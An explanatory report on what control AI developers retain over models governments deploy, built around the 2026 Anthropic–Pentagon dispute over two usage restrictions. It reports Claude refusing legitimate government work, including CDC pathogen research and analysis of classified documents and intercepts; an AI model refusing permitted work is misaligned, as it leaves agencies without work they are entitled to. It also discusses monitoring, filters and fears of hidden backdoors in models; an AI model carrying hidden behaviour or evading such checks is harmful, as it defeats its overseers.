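# Why governments resist developers' control over the AI models they deploy

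## What can a developer still control after a government has its model?

Governments buy large language models, AI systems that produce text, code and analysis in response to written requests, from a few private companies. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin described in some detail how the military ran the model. By the summer of 2025, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since that September) had prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*.

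A company that sells a model usually wants some control over it afterwards, such as the power to rule out certain uses, correct faults, or drop a customer who abuses the product. Government buyers, especially military ones, increasingly refuse to allow this, because a company that can limit or stop a model can also limit or stop the work that depends on it. The best-known clash came in early 2026, when the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic from its systems after the company declined to give up two restrictions on the use of Claude. European governments also worry that a foreign state could order a company to cut them off.

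The developer trains the model, and the supplier sells it to the government. The supplier may be the developer itself, a cloud company or a defense contractor. How much control either keeps depends first on where the model runs and who operates the machines.

### Ways of delivering a model

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a very large file of numbers set during training. To use the model, an operator loads the weights onto suitable processors and runs ordinary software that passes requests through the model and returns the results. Without the developer's involvement, anyone with the weights and the hardware can run the model, copy it and, with some skill, retrain it. Using the model does not change its weights, so it learns nothing lasting from a conversation unless someone trains it again.

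In the simplest arrangement, the developer hosts the model on its own servers. Officials use an account to send requests and receive answers over the internet, and the government never holds the weights.

Often a large cloud company hosts the model instead. Google, for example, offers Claude on its Vertex AI platform, which according to Tom's Hardware complies with FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services. The cloud company operates the machines, and the developer's control depends on its agreement with that company. The government may have no direct contract with the developer.

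A government cloud region is a part of a cloud company's data centers set apart for public bodies, with stricter rules on who may work there and what data may enter. The Pentagon grades cloud services by "Impact Level", based on how sensitive the data is. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, authorized Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5 and for FedRAMP's "High" tier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these as the top cloud certifications for unclassified and controlled unclassified information.

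Classified work often takes place on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or to the supplier. Someone brings in a copy of the weights, on a disk or through a controlled transfer, and the network's operator runs it from then on. The operator may be an agency or a contractor with security clearance. A government can also take delivery of the weights and run them on its own machines, so that it doesn't depend on a cloud company or contractor for access.

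Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone, including a defense ministry, can download an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it.

These arrangements overlap in practice. A commercial partner can operate a model inside a classified environment, which is roughly how the Pentagon came to use Claude.

### The developer's levers

A usage policy is a set of contract terms listing what the customer may not do with the model. A customer who breaks them risks losing the service or being sued. Anthropic stated in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington, that it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy. The terms can differ between customers. By January 2026, the policy for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but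 still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

During training, the developer steers the model toward declining certain requests. That tendency is stored in the model's weights, so a copy on a disconnected machine will refuse much as a copy on the developer's servers does. Refusals are also imprecise. The model has little to go on beyond the text it receives, so an expert with a good reason to ask may get the same answer as someone with a bad one. In 2025, the general commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency thought the limits were malicious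 or even negligent.

Real-time filters are separate programs, usually smaller models called classifiers, that score each request or answer as it passes and can block it. Because they are separate from the model's weights, a developer can loosen or tighten them for one group of customers without retraining the model. Anthropic, for example, gives vetted security professionals access to its models with "reduced blocking classifiers". But whoever operates the machines running the model can leave the filters out or switch them off.

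A developer monitors a model by keeping and reading records of how customers use it. These records may be full logs of requests or only a score for each one. Monitoring lets the developer notice breaches of its usage policy that it would otherwise have to hear about from the customer, the press or a whistleblower.

A developer can also update the product whenever it likes if the model runs on its own servers. It can switch to newer weights under the same product name, adjust the filters, or rewrite the standing instructions that the software adds to every request. If the model runs on someone else's machines, the developer can only offer a new version and wait for the operator to install it.

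The developer's remaining control is its ability to withdraw access. If it hosts the model itself, it can close the customer's account, and the customer's next request fails. Ordinary online software works the same way. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) gives the example of a service that can cut off a customer for non-payment. The customer can also end access without the developer's cooperation. When President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, the General Services Administration suspended the company's models on USAi, the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access.

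Who operates the machines largely decides which of the developer's levers remain:

| Where the model runs | Usage policy | Trained refusals | Real-time filters | Monitoring | Updates | Withdrawal of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Yes, with means to enforce it | Yes | Yes | Yes | At any time | Directly |
| Partner's cloud | Yes, often through the partner | Yes | By agreement with the partner | By agreement with the partner | Partner installs them | Through the partner |
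| Government cloud region | Yes, with less means to enforce it | Yes | By agreement, within government security rules | Only what the government permits | After security approval | Through the host |
| Air-gapped network | On paper | Yes | Only if the operator runs them | No | Only as a new version the operator brings in | No |
| Government's own machines | On paper | Yes, until the government retrains the model | Only if the government runs them | No | Only if the government installs them | No |
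| Open-weight download | License terms only | Yes, until a user retrains the model | Only if the user runs them | No | Users may ignore them | No |

A contract can change some of these usual arrangements. A government could agree to send usage records back to the developer. A supplier could ship the software around the model with a license that expires on a set date. The expiry would work even on a disconnected machine until the operator removed the check. The weights are only numbers and contain no such check.

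Withdrawing a model, monitoring it and updating it remotely all require a connection to the running system or the cooperation of whoever operates it, so the developer loses these controls once someone else runs the model and the connection is cut. Training and contract terms still apply. The effects of training are part of every copy of the model, and a signed usage policy binds the customer wherever the model runs, although on a closed network the developer can't tell whether the customer is following it.

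### Claude Gov

Claude Gov, for example, is a set of models that Anthropic built for US national security customers and restricts to people who work in classified environments. The Pentagon has used it since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training it toward human values and intentions, running safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and binding users to its usage policy. According to facts the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed, Claude Gov keeps the training but replaces the real-time safeguards with a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene or affect the model's behavior. The usage policy still applies, but Judge Lin called it "a purely contractual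 limit". Anthropic has no technical means to enforce it and cannot check compliance by directly observing the Pentagon's use.

Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. After that, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, read the prompts that military users enter, or run a filter that blocks requests. Its remaining means of control are its contract and the training it has already given the model.

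Most of this account comes from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who is not a neutral witness. His declaration still deserves weight because the Pentagon had the motive and technical knowledge to contradict him but offered no evidence against him on this point. Its case for excluding Anthropic had rested on the claim that the company retained access to its deployed models, and it backed away from that claim. The Pentagon also relied on his description of its own testing.

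The Pentagon argued differently before the appeals court in Washington. Under Secretary of War Emil Michael, its chief negotiator with Anthropic, filed a declaration that listed ways the company could affect its models before and after delivery, and referred to cleared Anthropic engineers. Anthropic replied that it has "no back door or remote kill switch", and that its engineers could work on a deployed model only if the Pentagon gave them access, and then under the Pentagon's oversight. The two sides disagree less than it seems. An engineer admitted to the Pentagon's network can influence the model, but the Pentagon can end that access, so this gives the company much less control than the ability to switch off a model from its own offices.

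### Influence through training and later versions

A developer can still shape its model before delivery, though it loses that control afterward. Anthropic's lawyers have said the company can influence how its models work for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment". Before then, the developer chooses the training data and decides which requests the model should decline and how it should handle doubtful ones. These choices become part of the weights, so they remain in the model on the classified network.

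A developer still has considerable control over its model through training, as the two versions of Claude show. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material better than its commercial models, which may refuse to work with it, and Tom's Hardware quoted a description of the government version as one that "refuses less". A company that can do this can also train a model to refuse more. The appeals court's majority gave this point great weight when it ruled for the Pentagon in September 2026. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges cited Anthropic's own admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude.

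This is compatible with Judge Lin's finding that the usage policy is purely contractual, because the policy restricts the purposes a model is used for, while training affects how the model responds to requests. Suppose an analyst asks a model to match the names in two lists. The request reads much the same whether the lists contain foreign suspects or American citizens with no connection to any crime, and the model often has no reliable way to tell. Training can make some forbidden uses harder, but it cannot make a model enforce a ban on mass surveillance on its own, and a developer that tried would probably block a good deal of permitted work as well.

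The government checks what training has put into a model's weights by testing the model. Before each new Claude model goes into operational use, the cloud providers and the Pentagon run their own security tests and evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this work, but it responds to feedback. The tests could miss a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances, because nobody can try every possible prompt or yet determine everything a model might do by examining its weights.

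Michael raised this kind of fear in the memorandum that justified excluding Anthropic, where he wrote of "hidden biases or backdoors" in a black box. The worry is reasonable for models in general, but it is a weaker reason to single out Anthropic, because all large language models are opaque and the Pentagon conceded before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than the others. The Pentagon also did not explain why its own tests would miss such a flaw.

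The developer's other way to affect the system a government uses is through later versions of the model. Conventional software changes through patches, and Judge Lin noted that many defense technology vendors could use an update to slip in an unwanted function if they wished to. Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model this way. It must train a new model that replaces the old one completely. The new model then goes through the same testing, and the Pentagon decides when to deploy it. Because a deployed model is static, new data can reach the Pentagon only in a new model that it has chosen to install. The same limit applies to the "drift" that Michael's memorandum warned of, in which Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

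If nobody can alter a model from outside, the government is protected against unwelcome changes, but the developer cannot repair the model from outside either. If Anthropic found a dangerous fault in a copy on a classified network, it could warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement, but the faulty copy would keep running until the operator stopped it.

A frozen model also becomes outdated, because its knowledge stops at the end of its training and newer models surpass it. An agency that has built its work around one will eventually want its successor, which gives the developer bargaining power again. The developer can ask for new terms, train the successor differently, or decline to supply one. In its public statement before the break in February 2026, Anthropic promised that if the Pentagon dropped it, it would help with the move to another provider and avoid disrupting military operations.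 That promise did not oblige the company to keep supplying new models on the Pentagon's terms.

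## Why do military and intelligence buyers reject a supplier's limits?

The Pentagon used Claude for about a year under a usage policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those restrictions were in force, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not identified any supply-chain risk from the company before March 2, 2026. The disagreement began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for a term allowing any lawful use.

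Officials and their supporters object to a supplier's limits on grounds of availability, accountability, security and leverage. They often treat these objections as one, but each applies to a different kind of control. For example, the risk of hacking gives a buyer good reason to refuse a remote shutdown channel, but no reason to refuse a written ban on one use.

### Availability

Soldiers and analysts plan around the tools they have, and if a model declines a request or goes offline during an operation, they may have no time to find another. Even a rarely enforced limit is a problem, because planners have to allow for the chance that it will apply. The Pentagon said it could not rely on Anthropic because the company might cut off access at any time over its "ideological" views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).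 The Justice Department argued that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and could disable military systems during operations, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

Under Secretary Michael said in a declaration that, at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two restrictions. Michael had earlier described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself. An exception makes a ban more flexible, so Anthropic could fairly present the offer as a concession. But a commander who had to wait for the company's answer would still have a serious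 problem.

Anthropic's main reply is that it cannot reach a model on a classified network, so it cannot stop one in the middle of an operation. Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* quotes Anthropic's lawyers, who said the government had since abandoned its claim that the company would have an "operational veto". They said the government now feared that Anthropic would secretly build limits into a future model before delivery, and that the Pentagon's tests might miss them.

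The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted a version of this concern in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a 2–1 majority, reasoned that the Pentagon needs new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes each one. He wrote that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

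Developers answer that published limits are predictable. A commander who knows that a contract rules out autonomous weapons can use another system for them. This argument works well for a short list of banned uses, but less well for trained behavior. The D.C. Circuit quoted Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan as saying that the company trains Claude to follow "a set of normative principles", which include weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. A model applies such principles to requests nobody anticipated, so even a user who has read the principles may not know what the model will do.

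At oral argument in May 2026, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's lack of trust in the vendor were enough to justify the Pentagon's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Unpredictability also supports the developer's case for limits, because a weapon that picks the wrong target fails its commander too and does more harm than one that refuses to fire. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Michael that the two restrictions came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be.

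The Pentagon can reply that it has long experience of testing weapons and should judge for itself when one is ready. Although the developer knows the model better, the military knows more about the conditions in which it would use it. In its statement of February 27, 2026, Anthropic based its reliability argument on "today's frontier AI models", so the case for this restriction should weaken if models become dependable enough.

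### Accountability

Many officials would object to a company deciding what the military may do with a model even if the model worked perfectly. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that "military authority and operational control" belong to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argued that the people "most accountable to the American people" should define the terms of war, not profit-seeking corporations.

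Voters can remove a president, Congress can withhold money or change the law, and courts can review at least some military conduct, but the public has no comparable power over a company's executives. If every supplier added its own conditions, what a unit could do might also depend on whose software it was using.

Amodei accepted much of this. In his statement of February 26, 2026, he said that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. In his view, the company was only declining to supply its product for two purposes, which the government remained free to pursue with another product.

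Amodei argued that obeying the law may not be enough when it comes to surveillance. He wrote to Michael that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Reading and combining millions of people's records used to take more staff than any agency had, so lawmakers had less reason to restrict it. A model can do that work cheaply, so an agency might build detailed profiles of ordinary people from records it lawfully holds, although no legislature ever chose to permit this. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

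The buyers' best argument is that Congress should fix gaps in the law, not an unelected company like Anthropic. But Congress may take years to act. Until then, a contract that allows any lawful use lets the executive branch decide, at least at first, what the law allows, and in intelligence work it may do so in secret. A supplier's restriction is a poor substitute for legislation, but in the meantime it may be the only limit on a new kind of surveillance.

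The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on February 24. If the Pentagon never wanted these uses, the restrictions would have little practical effect on it, and it was mainly defending its right to decide.

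People with military experience disagree about the case. Former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, several former service secretaries and a group of retired senior officers filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, while Thayer's institute filed the only outside brief for the government. Someone could think the Pentagon should refuse Anthropic's restrictions and still support the company in court because they think branding it a security risk was wrong.

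### Security

If a supplier can update or stop a model remotely, an attacker who breaks into the supplier may be able to do the same. The attacker might steal an employee's password, or a foreign intelligence service might recruit someone on the staff. A buyer may therefore refuse the remote connection even if it trusts the supplier completely.

This concern is much older than the dispute with Anthropic. In 2010, Congress worried that the global technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack, and gave the department power to exclude risky suppliers. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

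The security argument is strong against a model that runs on a developer's own servers. It is much weaker against Claude Gov, since Judge Lin found that Anthropic has no access to deployed copies. It does not apply to the two disputed restrictions, because they are contract clauses and give a hacker no way into a network.

An attacker could still tamper with a model during training, before the government receives it. Michael's memorandum described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and the Pentagon has good reason to test for tampering. But an attacker could also tamper with a model from a company that accepts any lawful use, so the risk doesn't justify treating a supplier that restricts use differently.

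Closing the connection also prevents the developer from noticing when a thief or a rogue employee misuses the model, so the government has to watch for misuse itself. A military buyer may reasonably accept that responsibility, since its own security staff can watch a classified network and it has strong reasons to keep outsiders from seeing the prompts.

### Leverage

A buyer that builds its work around one supplier's model has a harder time leaving that supplier. In September 2025, The Decoder reported that Claude models were in some cases the only advanced systems cleared for top-secret work. Defense contractors had also built Claude into products they sold to the government, so the Pentagon could depend on Anthropic through agreements it had not negotiated. In March 2026, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

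Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer argued that a company may decline the government's business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while it keeps "a private veto over lawful operations". He thought a supplier's power to withhold a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, was a risk even if the supplier did not intend sabotage.

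Anthropic replied that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Its lawyers told the appeals court that the company had never disputed that the department "may choose its contractors." Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. After the Pentagon canceled its $200 million contract with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply the military, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon’s claims about its control over AI technology* (2026).

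Competition limits a supplier's leverage but does not remove it at once. A customer that needs six months to switch still depends on the supplier during that time, which could be a long time in a war. It may also struggle to find every place where its contractors use the model. Katsas took that difficulty into account when he wrote that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining each contractor's possible uses of Claude.

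The buyer also has leverage. At the February meeting, Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, thought any replacement supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic made a similar argument in October 2026, when it asked the court to reconsider.

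Choosing another supplier protects the Pentagon from a company whose conditions it dislikes, but it protects the company only if a company that refuses a contract term loses only that contract. Anthropic also lost access to other defense contractors' military work, a much larger penalty than losing one customer.

### Refusals in government use

Claude has refused requests from government users. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from performing requested tasks "on more than one occasion".

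The best-documented case is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which met refusals in 2025 while using the general commercial model. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological weapons, so a public health agency that studies dangerous pathogens could easily encounter refusals.

After Anthropic intervened, an email in the court record, apparently from the company, described the issue as "almost resolved". Judge Lin found no indication that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome. The case shows that a general-purpose product can obstruct legitimate government work and that a supplier can fix the problem when the customer reports it.

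The other refusals are harder to assess. PJ Media reported that, according to the appellate record, Claude declined some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. PJ Media is an opinion site, and its article named the wrong judge as the majority's author, so its account calls for some caution. The article also gave no dates and did not explain what happened to each request.

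The general remedy for these refusals was Claude Gov. The refusals are good evidence for the availability argument, because reading classified documents and violent intercepts is ordinary intelligence work. Anthropic later refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, but the refusals are poor evidence against those restrictions. None of the reported examples involved either use, and removing the two clauses from the contract would not have changed how the model responded.

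Anthropic's usage policy blocked some government work before it began. In September 2025, unnamed officials told Semafor that the company had recently declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies because it would not make exceptions for tasks such as surveilling US citizens. The policy also limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude. The officials worried that Anthropic used vague terms and enforced them selectively, according to its politics. Vague terms would weaken the claim that published limits are predictable, but the officials' suspicion does not prove that Anthropic's enforcement was political.

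These reports seem to conflict with Anthropic's statement in February 2026 that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had "not affected a single government mission". The reports and the statement could both be true if the company meant work already under way, or only the terms it had negotiated for national security customers. That distinction would matter little to an agency that wanted to use Claude for surveillance and could not.

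The Pentagon also cited a dispute over a military operation. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in the operation, and Michael wrote that the question left the Pentagon unsure whether the company might disable its own software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports in the court record linked the questions to the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to it. The incident gave the Pentagon a reason to ask what the contract covered, but there is no sign that it interrupted the operation.

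### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to a military intelligence customer. The Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported in August that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic eavesdropping agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft opened a review, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit within Israel's defense ministry.

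Microsoft examined its own business records without reading the customer's data. Smith said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. He explained that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity services.

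The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved its data out of the Dutch data center, within days of the first article. Intelligence sources told the paper that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, which Amazon did not confirm. An Israeli official said Microsoft's decision did not damage the military's capabilities.

Military buyers can reasonably take it as a warning that Microsoft enforced its terms against an intelligence unit in wartime, which it could do because it ran the machines. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had published what the unit was doing, which suggests that hosting a customer's data is not enough for a supplier to know how the customer uses it. If the Guardian's account is right, the unit also had time to move the recordings elsewhere, so Microsoft's withdrawal may not have ended the surveillance.

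## What happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon?

According to Judge Lin's March 2026 *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024. They did so through a partnership with Palantir, a company that builds data-analysis software for the military. Claude became part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence. Analysts used Maven to look through satellite images and drone footage, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, which summarized BBC reporting. Claude and other language models then helped them identify possible targets and write one-page reports for their superiors.

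In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into more of the department's work. A month later, Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

### The two restrictions

The dispute grew out of talks in the fall of 2025 about expanding the Pentagon's use of Claude by adding it to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions so that the department, its contractors and its subcontractors could use every version of Claude for any lawful purpose. Hegseth made "any lawful use" a required term in the Pentagon's AI contracts in January 2026. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

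Lethal autonomous warfare means using weapons that choose and attack people without a human making the decision. The restriction on it still let analysts use Claude to look for possible targets, as they did in Maven. The surveillance restriction covered only Americans, so foreign intelligence work could continue. Both restrictions had applied since the Pentagon started using Claude Gov in March 2025, so Anthropic was trying to keep part of the existing terms, while the Pentagon wanted new ones.

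Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases". He told CBS News in late February that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). He added that, to some degree, people had to trust the military to act properly.

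If Michael was right about the law, the two restrictions would have added little protection at the time. However, the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies, but it would need Anthropic's consent to change a contract. A written ban would also have let a company argue about what counts as mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted to end that kind of influence over military decisions.

### The ultimatum

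The argument became public in January. Amodei published an essay that called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and press reports quoted Hegseth saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In early February, Michael complained to reporters that a company could not sell AI to the department and then refuse to let it do "Department of War things". Amodei discussed the same subject in a New York Times interview on February 12. The emails stayed respectful, although both men grumbled in them about the "noise" in the press.

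Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not suggest that it was unsafe, insecure or compromised. He then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to allow any lawful use of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Alternatively, he raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it.

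Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, told CNBC that he did not think the Pentagon should be threatening AI companies with the Korean War-era Defense Production Act, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). He also said he shared Anthropic's limits on military use, although OpenAI had already agreed to let the Pentagon use its tools in any lawful situation.

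Amodei refused the terms in a public statement on February 26. He wrote that in a few situations AI could harm democratic values instead of protecting them, and that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with the company, but that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Neither man cited a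 law that gave him these powers.

Hegseth's ban on all business would have kept a company from working as a defense contractor just for using Claude in a customer-service chatbot. The government's lawyers later read the ban much more narrowly, telling Judge Lin that contractors would not lose Pentagon work for using Anthropic's products elsewhere. They also agreed that the designation before her would not stop a contractor with a general license for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from using it to write software for a national security system.

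A source told Axios that Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal just as Hegseth posted (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026). The source said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including their locations, web browsing and financial information bought from data brokers.

This account rests on one unnamed person, so it can't settle what the Pentagon wanted. If it is accurate, the surveillance restriction had practical consequences. An agency might buy such data lawfully and not consider analyzing it mass surveillance, in which case the Pentagon could honestly say it had no plans for mass surveillance.

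Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei told his employees in a memo that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", and that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "just straight up lies". The memo leaked the following week, and the Pentagon later cited it in court as a reason to distrust Anthropic. But Judge Lin noted that Hegseth could not have relied on it when he designated the company, because there was no sign that anyone in the government had seen it by then.

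### The designations and the last contract talks

The Pentagon prepared its written justification after Hegseth's announcement. Michael completed a four-page memorandum on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On March 4, Anthropic received two letters designating it under separate laws. The designations took effect immediately and had no end date. Anthropic had 30 days to appeal to the department.

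Michael wrote that a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had become an unacceptable threat to national security. He blamed Anthropic for insisting on terms stricter than the law, allegedly demanding a say in operations, and using the press during private talks. He also blamed an executive's questions about Claude's role in a military operation.

On the morning of March 4, Michael also sent Amodei new contract language. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found this hard to reconcile with his description of Anthropic, two days earlier, as a "hostile" company. The government argued that the continuing talks showed it was not punishing Anthropic for speaking out, because it would otherwise have stopped negotiating after Amodei's public statements.

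On March 5, the Pentagon announced that it had told Anthropic's leaders the company and its products were a supply-chain risk, "effective immediately". Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) said this appeared to end the chance of further negotiation. The same day, the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days and to write the ban into all current and future contracts with defense companies.

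Civilian agencies had already begun cutting their ties. The State Department told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, ordered the company to stop work.

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. By early April, one court had suspended the government-wide measures and the other had refused to suspend the remaining Pentagon designation. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, explained that the company could therefore work with other federal agencies but not with the Pentagon. Defense contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

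### Removing Claude

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, the day after Hegseth set his six-month limit. Anthropic's models supported US operations in the war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Michael said in June that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of the move to other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on September 10 he put the figure at about 90% for classified systems. He said that "all" of the work involving Maven or Palantir had moved "months ago" and that the Pentagon would finish by the end of September.

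On October 5, a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC had asked about interviews in which several people said Claude was still widely used. People familiar with the matter said the Pentagon had been using it as recently as the week before for research, intelligence gathering and military operations against Iran. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which carried the BBC's report, added that multiple sources said Claude was embedded in Maven.

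This is hard to reconcile with what Michael said in September. He was defending a policy he had helped create, so he had reason to present the removal as quick and painless. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, some of whom may have had outdated or partial knowledge of Maven. Claude might also have stayed in parts of the platform that Michael wasn't counting. Even by the Pentagon's account, it didn't fully stop using Claude until more than seven months after Hegseth ordered it removed within six.

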